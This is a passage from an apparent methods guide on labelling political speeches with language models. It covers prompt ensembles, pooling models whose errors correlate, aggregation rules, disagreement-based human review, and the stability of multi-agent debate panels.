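A completed script is still only one wording. Two researchers could fill in the definition and the indicators differently and get different party gaps. If the script halves the standard deviation between prompts, from 4 points to 2, the average of twenty runs of one script still has a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. The average of twenty unscripted prompts, run once each, has a standard deviation of 1.0. Using ten different versions of the script, with two runs each, would reduce it to about 0.8.

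The political scientist can therefore use the template for every prompt in her ensemble. She keeps the meaning of the definition and the borderline rule the same, and varies their phrasing, the order of the labels and the choice of examples.

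## Pooling different models

A prompt ensemble sends every prompt to the same model. If that model mistakes sarcastic praise for real praise, it will probably do so under most wordings and in nearly every run, so averaging will not remove the error. A model from another company may recognize the sarcasm but make mistakes on other speeches, in which case pooling the two can cancel some of the errors. Pooling will not correct the error if both models miss the sarcasm.

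In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. After subtracting each model's average answer to a question, the researchers found a correlation of about zero between the errors left in its separate runs, so more runs would average them away. But the models' average answers tended to miss in the same direction. These errors had a correlation of 0.83 between pairs of models, or about 0.65 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. Pooling 15 models with independent errors would have reduced this part of the error by a factor of 3.9. In the two comparisons that pooled all 15, the actual factors were 1.00 and 1.04.

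### How far averaging can go

Suppose the political scientist asks $n$ models to rate the incivility of each speech from 0 to 100, and averages their ratings. Each model's errors have the variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have the correlation $r$. The variance of a sum is the sum of the $n$ variances and the $n(n-1)$ covariances, each of which is $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

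$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

The table shows how much of one model's variance remains.

| Error correlation | 2 models | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 47% | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 87% | 84% | 82% | 80% |

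If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models leaves 60 percent of a single model's error variance, and no number of models brings it below 50 percent. If one model's ratings are typically off by 20 points, the average of five will be off by about 15.5, compared with 8.9 if their errors were independent. The formula also assumes that each model's errors average to zero. If every model rates harsh criticism ten points too high, the pooled rating will also be ten points too high.

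The same arithmetic gives the number of independent models that a pool is worth, $n/(1+(n-1)r)$. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, $r$, was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent models. Five of them were worth almost 2.0.

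### Measuring whether models share their errors

For labels, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use a simpler measure, which needs only a set of texts with gold labels. If $E_a$ is the set of texts that model $a$ mislabels and $E_b$ the set that model $b$ mislabels, their overlap is

$$J_{ab}=\frac{|E_a\cap E_b|}{|E_a\cup E_b|}$$

Suppose one model mislabels 200 of the 1,000 speeches and another mislabels 150, including 100 that the first also mislabels. Together they mislabel 250 different speeches, so the overlap is 100/250 = 0.40. If their errors were independent, they would both mislabel only about 30 of the same speeches, and the overlap would be about 0.09.

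Timoneda and Vallejo Vera computed the overlap for the five best generative configurations on each task, where a configuration is a text-writing model with a particular style of prompt. They also included the older model RoBERTa.

| Task | Two generative configurations, on average | A generative configuration and RoBERTa | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil or uncivil tweets | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
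| Articles about political threats | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Two of the five configurations for the tweets used the same model, Mistral, which may have raised the overlap. But the overlap was even higher for the articles, where each of the five used a different model.

RoBERTa's errors probably differ because it learned the boundary between categories from the coders' own labels, while the generative models rely mostly on their general training. That makes it a useful addition to a pool, but it needs many hand-labelled examples. It learned from roughly 2,600 for the tweets, and the political scientist has only 1,000 speeches in total.

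Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often, but so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. Pooling may therefore help less with better models. In Kohli's data, the average error correlation was 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

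With only two possible labels, two models that both mislabel a speech must give it the same wrong label. With more labels, they can choose different wrong ones, which are less likely to outvote the correct label. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) therefore also measures how often both models chose the same wrong label, as a share of the texts they both mislabelled.

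### Why a majority can outvote the right answer

All five generative configurations mislabelled 298 of the tweets, about 10 percent. RoBERTa labelled 182 of these correctly, but a simple majority vote would still get all 182 wrong, by five votes to one. At least one of the six classifiers was right on 96 percent of the tweets, so combining them could in principle reach that accuracy, but an equal vote cannot exceed 90 percent.

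Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that a rule that always returns one of the models' own answers cannot have an accuracy above $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of items that every model gets wrong. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed the same 17, so no vote among them could have got more than 95 percent right.

The overlap between pairs of models does not determine this limit, or how well a vote will do. Suppose three models each mislabel 50 of 100 difficult speeches, and every pair has 25 errors in common. There are at least two ways this could happen:

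| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches all three get wrong | 25 | 0 |
| Speeches exactly two get wrong | 0 | 75 |
| Speeches exactly one gets wrong | 75 | 0 |
| Speeches all three get right | 0 | 25 |
| Correct by majority vote | 75 | 25 |

Every pair of models has an overlap of 0.33 in both patterns, yet the majority vote does three times as well in pattern A. Pattern B has the higher theoretical limit, since at least one model is right on every speech, but the vote mislabels 75 of them. Researchers can therefore use overlap to help judge whether a pool is worth trying, but they still have to test the pool.

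In practice, a pool of models can also score far below its limit, which is the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), that share was 98.4 percent for 15 models. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 percent right, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. When several models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

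### Weighting votes and dropping models

An equal vote is easy to explain and reproduce, but it gives weak models as much weight as strong ones. An alternative is to give more accurate models more weight. If errors were independent, the best weight for a model with accuracy $p$ would be $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Even this weighting would rarely correct the vote on the 182 tweets. To outvote five models that are each right 70 percent of the time, a sixth would need to be 98.6 percent accurate.

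Kohli compared several rules on four tasks with 1,000 items each. Dawid–Skene estimates each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without gold labels. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Task | Equal votes | Weighted by accuracy | Dawid–Skene | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0 | 72.2 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
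| More plausible explanation | 88.7 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 91.2 |
| Better chatbot reply | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 |

Weighting by accuracy made almost no difference. Dawid–Skene is weak here because it treats agreement as evidence of correctness, and these models often agree on wrong answers. Kohli picked the best single model on the same items used to score it, which slightly inflates its score but is unlikely to explain a gap of 6.5 points.

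Dropping models can help more than reweighting them. Kohli pooled nine models, and removing any one of six of them raised accuracy on the first task. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most, by 1.3 points, although its accuracy was about average. Its errors were very similar to those of two other models, so it mostly added votes for mistakes they already made. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which labelled social media posts about a US election, a vote of five models agreed slightly less with human labels than a vote of three.

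Timoneda and Vallejo Vera advise dropping only models that are clear outliers, because a model with poor overall accuracy can still be the best at one category. RoBERTa missed 26 percent of the articles that conveyed a threat, while the best generative configuration missed 54 percent. For "unclear" articles, RoBERTa missed 82 percent and the generative configuration missed 52 percent.

### Learning how to combine the labels

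A learned rule uses gold labels to work out how much each model's label should count, given what the others say. The usual choice is a logistic regression with the gold label as the outcome and the models' labels as predictors. With $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ equal to 1 if the respective model says "uncivil" and 0 otherwise, the political scientist might get

$$P(\text{uncivil})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(-2.5+0.8x_1+0.8x_2+2.6x_3)}}$$

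Models 1 and 2 make similar mistakes here, so each gets a small weight. The probability of "uncivil" is 0.29 if only those two models return that label. It is 0.52 if only model 3 does, so in that case the rule overrides the majority.

She must fit the rule without the gold labels of the speeches it will predict, or it will look better than it is. She can divide the gold-labelled speeches into five parts, fit the weights on four and predict the fifth, and repeat this until she has predicted every part. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera combine three open-weight models in much the same way, mainly to narrow the confidence intervals of a corrected regression.

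Kirtac (2026), in *Learning to Aggregate Zero-Shot LLM Agents for Corporate Disclosure Classification*, gives a complete example. Three agents, each a model with its own prompt, read 18,420 announcements by US companies. One prompt focused on past performance, one on the outlook and one on risks. The agents did not see one another's answers. Each returned a label (positive, neutral or negative), a confidence score and a one-sentence reason. A logistic regression then used the labels, the confidence scores and the pattern of agreement to predict whether the company's share price would rise the next day. Kirtac fitted the regression on the earliest 60 percent of the announcements, tuned it on the next 20 percent and tested it once on the last 20 percent.

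The results are balanced accuracy scores, which average the success rate on days with a rise and the success rate on other days, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single agent | 0.561 |
| Majority vote | 0.573 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 0.584 |
| Learned rule | 0.612 |

When all three agents agreed, the learned rule barely improved on the majority vote (0.651 against 0.642). When they split two to one, the learned rule did clearly better (0.603 against 0.558). It can take account of which agent dissented and how confident that agent was, which a majority vote ignores.

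Some of the gain may not come from combining agents. The learned rule was trained on about 11,000 past price movements, while the votes used a fixed rule that counted "positive" as a rise and anything else as no rise. A regression trained on one agent's label and confidence would have been a fairer comparison, but Kirtac does not report one. The target also differs from that of a labelling study, since a share price can fall after an announcement that any expert would call positive. Few social scientists have 11,000 gold labels, and a researcher with 200 should use only a few predictors, such as one label per model.

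### When to adopt the pool

The political scientist can settle the question with her gold labels:

1. Draw a random sample of speeches, have experts label them, and split the sample in half.
2. On one half, compute each model's accuracy and the error overlap for every pair.
3. Using the same half, choose the best single model and one pooling rule, including how to break ties.
4. Compare the two on the other half, once.
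5. Adopt the pool only if it does better there.

If the overlap is very high, she can stop after choosing the best model and report the comparison in an appendix, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest. In the final comparison, she should check each party's errors separately. A pool that is slightly more accurate overall but mislabels one party's speeches more often could make the party coefficient less accurate.

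A small sample may not show whether the pool is more accurate than the single model. Suppose that, on 200 held-out speeches, the pool is right and the single model wrong on 14, and the reverse on 6. The pool is four percentage points more accurate, but if the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 12 percent of the time. With 400 speeches and the same proportions, the figure would be about 2 percent. When the evidence is as weak as in the 200-speech example, the single model is the better default because it is cheaper and a colleague who wants to repeat the study needs only one model to still be available.

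Studies that seem to disagree about pooling often use different comparisons. Nakamura and colleagues found that a majority vote across models raised Krippendorff's alpha with individual human coders by 0.07 over the average model, whereas Kohli compared the pool with the best model. A researcher who has no gold labels can't tell which model is best. Pooling protects her from picking a poor one, but she still won't know how accurate the pool is.

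### Using disagreement to choose what people review

Disagreement among the models can show which speeches need a human reader, even when the pool fails the test. If a share $p$ of the models label a speech "uncivil", we can measure their disagreement as $2p(1-p)$, which is 0 when they all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the more reliable half of their 14 tasks, Nakamura and colleagues found that disagreement averaged 0.08 on texts where three human coders agreed and 0.25 on texts where they did not.

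Repeated runs of one model are a less dependable guide to which texts human coders will disagree on. With GPT-OSS 20B, ten runs at temperature 1 gave inconsistent labels to 41 percent of the texts on which the coders disagreed and 11 percent of the others. With Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 2 percent for both. Nakamura and colleagues advise researchers to remove any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other before they measure disagreement between models, since that model's differing labels may only reflect poor ability.

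Experts can use the disputed texts to improve the codebook as well as to correct labels. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models from six companies label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, using an early codebook. Two experts then spent about three hours each labelling some of the most disputed remarks and explaining their reasons, and a model rewrote the codebook accordingly. On other remarks, the F1 score was 0.54 with the early codebook, 0.66 with the rewritten one, and 0.58 with one the experts had developed over six months. The comparison favours the short method, though, because the same experts had already spent those six months learning the material.

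Models can all agree on a wrong label. In Kohli's first task, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9 percent of them. Suppose five models agree on 800 of the 1,000 speeches and split three to two on 70. If 9 percent of the unanimous labels are wrong, there are 72 errors that a review of only the close splits would miss. The political scientist should therefore have her experts read a random sample of the unanimous speeches as well as the 70 close splits.

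She also has to keep the speeches she chose because the models disagreed on them apart from her random gold sample. They are harder than average, so including them would make the models look less accurate than they are. Sometimes the review will show that the definition is the problem. Of the "unclear" threat articles that all five generative configurations mislabelled, RoBERTa got only one in 44 right. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera take this as a sign that the codebook has reached its limit. In such a case, a clearer definition will probably help more than a seventh model.

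## Letting agents deliberate: procedure, and evidence on whether answers become more stable

In a panel, several model instances, called agents, read one another's answers and reasons and may then revise their own, whereas the models in a pool never see one another's labels. An agent that has spotted a veiled insult can point it out to two agents that missed it, which can't happen in a vote. But the two may also persuade the third to abandon its correct label, and the panel will then agree just as fully on the wrong one.

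### The standard procedure

Most panels follow a procedure from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers alone. The script then shows every agent the others' answers and reasoning and asks for an updated response, and it can repeat this step for several rounds. A majority vote or a separate judge model then determines the final answer.

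Three agents debating for two rounds got 81.8 percent of arithmetic problems right, compared with 69.0 percent for a majority vote and 67.0 percent for a single agent. On school mathematics the figures were 85, 81 and 77 percent, and the gap between debate and the vote was about as large as the uncertainty in each figure. The debating agents answered twice, while the voting agents apparently answered once, so some of the gain may come from the extra calls. Du and colleagues describe their agents as fairly "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

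Anyone who sets up a panel has to make several choices, and each can affect the labels.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | Three to five, sometimes ten |
| Models | Copies of one model, copies with different roles, or different models |
| Rounds | Two or three |
| Who sees what | Everyone's full reasoning, one neighbour's answer, or a summary |
| Final decision | Majority vote, average score, vote weighted by stated confidence, or a judge |
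| Stopping rule | A fixed number of rounds, unanimity, or a sign that the debate is stuck |

Weighting votes by confidence seems to make little difference. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes one comparison in which it did slightly better than a plain vote, but only after the researchers calibrated the confidence scores.

Stopping rules can save calls. *HCP-MAD* (2026) ends a debate between two agents if both keep their answers while still disagreeing, or if they keep swapping answers with each other. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a statistical test. After each round $r$, a judge model gives the panel a consensus score $s_r$ between 0 and 1. Earlier debates show how likely each score is when agents have usefully converged, $f_1(s)$, and when they have not, $f_0(s)$. The rule adds up the evidence:

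$$\Lambda_R=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log\frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}$$

With target error rates of 5 percent, the debate stops once the sum rises above 2.94 or falls below -2.94. In Morandi's worked example, a first score of 0.85 adds 4.71 to the sum, so one round is enough.

On school mathematics, the stopping rule cut the average from 15 calls to about four, and accuracy fell from 99 to 97 percent. On multiple-choice questions the rule failed because the judge's scores did not separate correct from incorrect consensus. As a result, 99.5 percent of the debates ran to the eight-round limit, and the computation roughly doubled. Labels such as "civil" and "uncivil" resemble multiple-choice answers in this respect, which is a reason to fix the number of rounds when agents assign them. A fixed number is also easier to replicate.

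### One speech, three agents

Suppose the political scientist gives three copies of a model this speech: "I congratulate the minister on reading her own bill. It took her only a year." Her codebook defines a speech as uncivil if it insults or demeans a person or group.

| Agent | First answer | After reading the others | After reading them again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uncivil: the praise is sarcastic and mocks her | Uncivil: sarcasm can demean | Civil: the target is the delay |
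| 2 | Civil: the speaker criticises a delay | Civil: the delay is a fair subject | Civil: unchanged |
| 3 | Civil: there is no insulting word | Civil: the sarcasm is mild | Civil: unchanged |

The agents vote two to one before the discussion and unanimously after it. Each agent has answered three times, so the label took nine calls. If she starts again with three new agents, two of them might notice the sarcasm first, and the discussion might then end with a unanimous vote for "uncivil".

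### Two senses of agreement

*Within-panel agreement* is how much the agents in one panel agree when their discussion ends. *Between-run agreement* is how often the whole procedure gives the same final answer when it is rerun from the start.

Agreement within panels can be much higher than agreement between them. Suppose she runs 100 panels on this speech and all of them reach consensus, 60 on "civil" and 40 on "uncivil". Agreement within panels is 100 percent, but two panels picked at random agree only 52 percent of the time. Two single runs would agree just as often if the model called the speech civil 60 percent of the time, so the eight extra calls have not made the label more stable.

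Agents can agree within each run and still reach different answers from one run to the next. This would happen, for example, if they always gave in to whichever agent had the longest first answer, since that answer is one ordinary random draw. Replicability depends on agreement between runs, but most experiments on panels report only what happens within a panel.

### Why discussion may leave the odds unchanged

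Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue mathematically in *Debate or Vote* that discussion alone does not make agents more accurate on average. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent, including itself, that gave that answer in the round.

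Take $N$ identical agents that all see one another, with a total weight of $S$ and a probability $p_t$ of answering "civil". On average, $Np_t$ of them will say "civil", so the expected probability in the next round is

$$E[p_{t+1}]=\frac{Sp_t+Np_t}{S+N}=p_t$$

A process whose expected next value equals its present value is a *martingale*. Some discussions correct an error and others introduce one, and over many panels the two balance out. The model works like Pólya's urn, in which one draws a coloured ball and returns it to the urn along with another of the same colour. Early draws influence all the later ones, but they favour neither colour on average.

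#### What this implies for repeated panels

The same model shows how far repeated panels drift apart. Their agents all start with the same probability $p_0$. The number of "civil" answers in a round has the variance $Np_t(1-p_t)$, so each round adds some spread between panels. With $S_0$ for the total weight at the start, the variance of the panels' probabilities after $T$ rounds of updating is

$$\operatorname{Var}(p_T)=p_0(1-p_0)\left[1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{N}{(S_0+tN)^2}\right)\right]$$

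With each round of deliberation, agents on the same panel agree with one another more often. But across all panels, an agent's last answer is still "civil" with probability $p_0$, so agents from two different panels agree exactly as often as before. If every panel becomes unanimous, the panels split in the proportions $p_0$ and $1-p_0$, as in the 60–40 example.

The table applies this to a speech that the model labels civil 60 percent of the time. In the third row, the starting weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and each agent gives one independent answer and two revisions.

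| Procedure | Calls | Two agents in the same group agree | Final label is "civil" | Two repetitions agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | – | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| Vote of three, no discussion | 3 | 52.0% | 64.8% | 54.4% |
| Panel of three in the urn model | 9 | 63.4% | 62.1% | 52.9% |
| Panel of three that always reaches consensus | 9 | 100% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| Vote of nine, no discussion | 9 | 52.0% | 73.3% | 60.9% |

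Discussion makes the final vote less stable here than a vote on the first three answers, because a vote's stability comes from independent errors. A panel whose members always give in to the initial majority is slightly more stable than the panels in the table, because its result is just a vote of three. For a speech with an 80 percent chance of "civil", two such panels would agree 81 percent of the time, while two independent votes of nine would agree 96 percent of the time, with each panel or vote taking nine calls.

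#### Tests and limits of the argument

Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting on the agents' first answers gave an average accuracy of 76.9 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for the best version of debate. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4 and 69.9 percent. Voting took five calls per question, whereas a debate with two rounds of revision takes 15. The agents' average accuracy changed little from round to round, as expected under the martingale model.

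They also tried to bias the process towards correct answers, for instance by letting an agent keep any answer that matched the previous majority. This raised the accuracy of debate with Qwen to 76.3 percent, still slightly below the plain vote.

In the benchmark closest to labelling, models predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. With Llama, debate was more accurate than voting in most versions, with up to 54.0 percent correct against 49.7 percent. Guessing would get about 50 percent, so this is weak support for panels.

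The proof covers identical agents that all see one another, and a few simpler arrangements. It can fail if each agent sees only some of the others. The assumption that agents consider only how many others gave each answer is more doubtful. It gives a careful argument the same effect as a careless one, but deliberation is supposed to help because good reasons persuade more often than bad ones.

### When beliefs leave their starting range

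Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tracked how agents' beliefs changed during deliberation. In each discussion, three copies of one model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for their five most likely candidates. The copies were arranged in a ring, so each read only one neighbour's previous answer, and they revised their answers five times. The experiment covered ten cases with three seeds on each of three open-weight models, for a total of 90 discussions.

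In many of the panels, agents ended up outside the range of the panel's starting opinions. This cannot happen in traditional models of opinion formation, where people average their views with those of their neighbours. An agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value in 77 percent of discussions with Llama-3.1-70B, 23 percent with Qwen3-32B and 27 percent with GPT-OSS 20B.

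Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, a belief $b_i$ towards which agent $i$ keeps returning whatever its neighbour says. With $x_i(k)$ for the agent's belief in round $k$ and $x_j(k)$ for its neighbour's,

$$x_i(k+1)=x_i(k)-\alpha\,[x_i(k)-x_j(k)]-\beta_i\,[x_i(k)-b_i]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the pull of the neighbour and $\beta_i$ the pull of the anchor.

Beliefs can leave their starting range without contradicting the martingale. In the urn model, a run of identical answers can also move every agent's belief from 0.6 to 0.9. A martingale rules out only movement in a predictable direction. Pokharel and Dantu tested for such movement by fitting their equation to two discussions of a case and predicting the changes in the third. For Llama, the anchor model explained 44 percent of the variance, compared with about 5 percent for the averaging models. It did no better than the averaging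 models for Qwen, and much worse for GPT-OSS. So Llama's beliefs seem to drift predictably, while the evidence for the other two is weak. The martingale proof also does not cover some arrangements of agents, including the ring.

Anchors would make answers more stable across repeated panels if the agents on every panel returned to the same anchor. By the equation, the average belief's distance from a shared anchor is multiplied by $1-\beta$ each round. With the estimated $\beta$ of about 0.34 and no new noise, 13 percent of the starting distance would remain after five rounds.

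But the anchor may be wrong, since Llama's panels favoured the correct disease at the end of only 43 percent of discussions, and the other two models' panels did so in 57 percent. The estimates are also uncertain. The confidence interval for an individual agent's $\beta_i$ included zero in 46 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the model. Pokharel and Dantu repeated each case three times but do not report how often the three panels reached the same diagnosis, which would have measured between-run agreement directly.

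### Does the exchange improve answers?

Logic puzzles suit debate because agents can check the answer to every step. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The agents had to work out each player's role from the players' statements. They discussed one player at a time and then revised their own solutions. A majority vote decided each role, with GPT-5 breaking ties. Wu and colleagues changed one feature of the panel at a time, testing each version on 100 puzzles.

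The study found that debate could improve the answers, mainly when the individual agents reasoned well and differed from one another. Letting agents see each other's confidence or choose the order of discussion made little difference. Good teams sometimes overturned a wrong consensus, but pressure from the majority also kept agents from correcting mistakes. The study examined accuracy and the course of each debate. It was not designed to test whether a second debate on the same puzzle would end with the same solution.

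Answers might improve after discussion because agents get a second try. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) tests this by comparing debate with private revision, which keeps the debate prompt and the number of calls but removes the exchange with peers. Debate scored higher than private revision in all eleven settings with reasoning models, and the difference was statistically clear in seven. This is the best evidence that reading other agents' answers can help, but in every setting some debates turned a right answer into a wrong one. The comparison also omits an alternative that takes less compute, which is to let one agent think longer. Raising GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning effort from low to medium improved its accuracy before any debate from 69.2 to 74.6 percent.

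Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found the opposite with smaller models. They had ten copies of a model with seven or eight billion parameters answer hard mathematics and science questions, then revise their answers twice, either after reading their peers' reasoning or by reconsidering their own answers alone. Debate was never more accurate than revising alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

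In the worst configuration, agents adopted the group's most common answer 85.5 percent of the time, and conformity was high even when agents had contact with only two peers. The vote also lost correct answers, since the share of problems that at least one agent solved was up to 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the vote got right. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran the experiments with their main model three times, which shows how stable the overall accuracy is, but not whether each problem got the same answer each time.

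The two studies may conflict because they used different models, since a model that reasons at length before replying is probably better at judging a peer's argument. That would be encouraging for panels of current models, which are much stronger than most of those in these experiments. But the two studies also used different questions and prompts, so their results don't establish that the models explain the conflict.

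Several rounds of debate can also make the agents' errors more alike. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three rounds brought limited gains in accuracy, and all the agents agreed on a wrong answer more often than when they reflected alone. The researchers then extended the debate to twelve rounds on questions that had initially divided the agents. The panel's effective number of independent voters, a measure like the one for pooled models, fell as the debate went on.

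Discussion occasionally breaks up an existing majority. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports that 2 of 500 questions had no majority answer before a standard debate, but 76 had none after one round. When each agent had to name a specific ground for its claim, the number went from 3 to 2 after one round. A political scientist could apply that rule by asking each agent to quote the words that make a speech uncivil.

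### When consensus stops being a warning sign

The only direct measurement of agreement between runs in this group of experiments comes from medicine. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models on 1,272 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 2,000 Vietnamese exam questions. Their panel uses nine calls per question. One call picks three specialist roles, three analyse the question separately, and one summarises the analyses. The specialists then read the summary and revise their answers, using three more calls, and the last call makes the decision.

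The three agents on a panel agreed much more often after consulting one another. Depending on the model and test, they were unanimous on 41 to 90 percent of the questions before consultation and on 65 to 97 percent after it. But the panel's final answers were about as accurate as a vote on the agents' three initial analyses, differing by at most 1.2 percentage points. A vote on five independent answers from one model was 0.9 to 4.4 points more accurate than the panel on the US exam and about as accurate on the Vietnamese one.

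Nguyen and colleagues then ran the questions again with other seeds. The table shows how often a unanimous answer changed.

| Model and exam | Three first answers | Panel after consultation | Five independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, US | 1.7% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, US | 0.7% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, US | 7.1% | 18.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Vietnamese | 3.2% | 11.7% | 1.1% |
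| Llama-3.3-70B, Vietnamese | 2.4% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Vietnamese | 13.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |

A unanimous panel changed its answer two to four times as often as three agents who agreed before consulting. Part of the difference arises because consultation produced unanimity on harder questions, where answers vary more anyway. Five matching answers are also a stricter filter than three. Consultation therefore did not necessarily make any single answer less stable. Even so, a researcher should have less confidence in a label that a panel agreed on after discussion than in one that three agents chose separately.

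Disagreement also became a worse predictor of wrong answers after consultation. Its AUROC was 62 to 69 percent before consultation and 54 to 57 percent after, where 50 percent is chance.

The reason is that agents gave in to the majority almost regardless of who was right. On questions with a two-to-one split, a lone dissenter with the correct answer switched to the majority's wrong one in 59 to 72 percent of cases, and a dissenter with a wrong answer switched in 63 to 78 percent. When Nguyen and colleagues simulated a panel with the same amount of consensus in which only wrong dissenters gave in, the AUROC stayed at 61 to 68 percent.

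Using three different models on the Vietnamese questions did not solve the problem. Unanimity rose from 39.6 to 78.9 percent, and the AUROC fell from 68.1 to 57.4. The exchange raised the weakest model's accuracy from 47.5 to 63.1 percent but changed the accuracy of the two stronger models by less than one percentage point.

For the political scientist, this means using the labels the agents gave *before* their discussion to choose which speeches experts should review, because afterward many of the hard speeches will look as clear as the easy ones.

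### Labelling and survey tasks

Few experiments test panels on the kinds of task that social scientists give to language models. The closest to text labelling is *MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025), in which pairs of agents looked at the photos and titles of 1,610 products from online shops and chose an attribute for each from a list, such as a dress's neckline. Accuracy improved in the first one or two rounds and then fluctuated. For two copies of GPT-4o, the gain in F1 score ranged from 0.2 to 3 percentage points across product categories. Many pairs converged on a wrong label, possibly because each agent gave too much weight to the other's view. Huang and Caragea ran the experiment three times, but this again tested the stability of the overall scores, not of each product's label.

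Agents may argue a lot about survey questions but rarely change their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, gave panels of two or three agents 50 questions about political and social issues from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. Each turn came with an instruction to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71 to 96 percent of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the panel, and in 10 to 19 percent under hostile instructions. But agents' first and last answers to the survey question were the same 92 to 97 percent of the time.

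Reported agreement on such a panel therefore depends mostly on the tone the researcher asked for. After an objection from its peer, Qwen3.8-27B usually kept its answer but went from endorsing its earlier reasoning completely to endorsing it mostly. All of these comparisons are within one debate. If an agent's first answer varies from run to run, its last answer will vary almost as much, but Qian did not set out to measure this.

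The agents on the medical panels gave in far more readily. Opinion questions have no correct answer for an agent to concede, and Qian also used newer models, so it is hard to tell which difference matters more.

A researcher might also want a panel to simulate a citizens' assembly or a focus group. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what such discussions leave out. They took 710 ethical dilemmas from a web forum and 1,044 public issues from news articles, broke the background of each into single facts, and marked those whose omission could change someone's judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no, and the agents then discussed the issue for three rounds. The table shows the share of marked facts that still appeared in at least one agent's reply when all agents could read one another's replies.

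| Model | Dilemmas, round 1 | Dilemmas, round 3 | News, round 1 | News, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 47% | 66% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 | 93% | 77% | 85% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 95% | 78% | 92% | 72% |

GPT-4.1 lost even more when agents could read only some of the others' replies, with about 72 percent of the important facts in the news issues gone by the third round. Some of the loss may reflect brevity, because an agent can consider a fact without mentioning it in a reply. But the other agents can't take that fact into account if they never read it.

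The agents' positions also converged and ended up much less varied than those in real online discussions, so a panel is a poor way to estimate how opinions are distributed in a population. A researcher who simulates 1,000 respondents and lets them talk in groups will lose some of the variation she wanted to measure. Wan and colleagues track facts and positions through each discussion, but they don't track whether a second discussion of the same issue loses the same facts or reaches the same conclusion.

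### What a panel's log must contain

The record of a panel needs to include the full record of each call and the information that connects the calls. The checklist that *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) provides for its own panels covers every agent's verdict and confidence, the speaking order, the complete role prompts and the code that combines the verdicts. The following list for the study of the speeches builds on that checklist.

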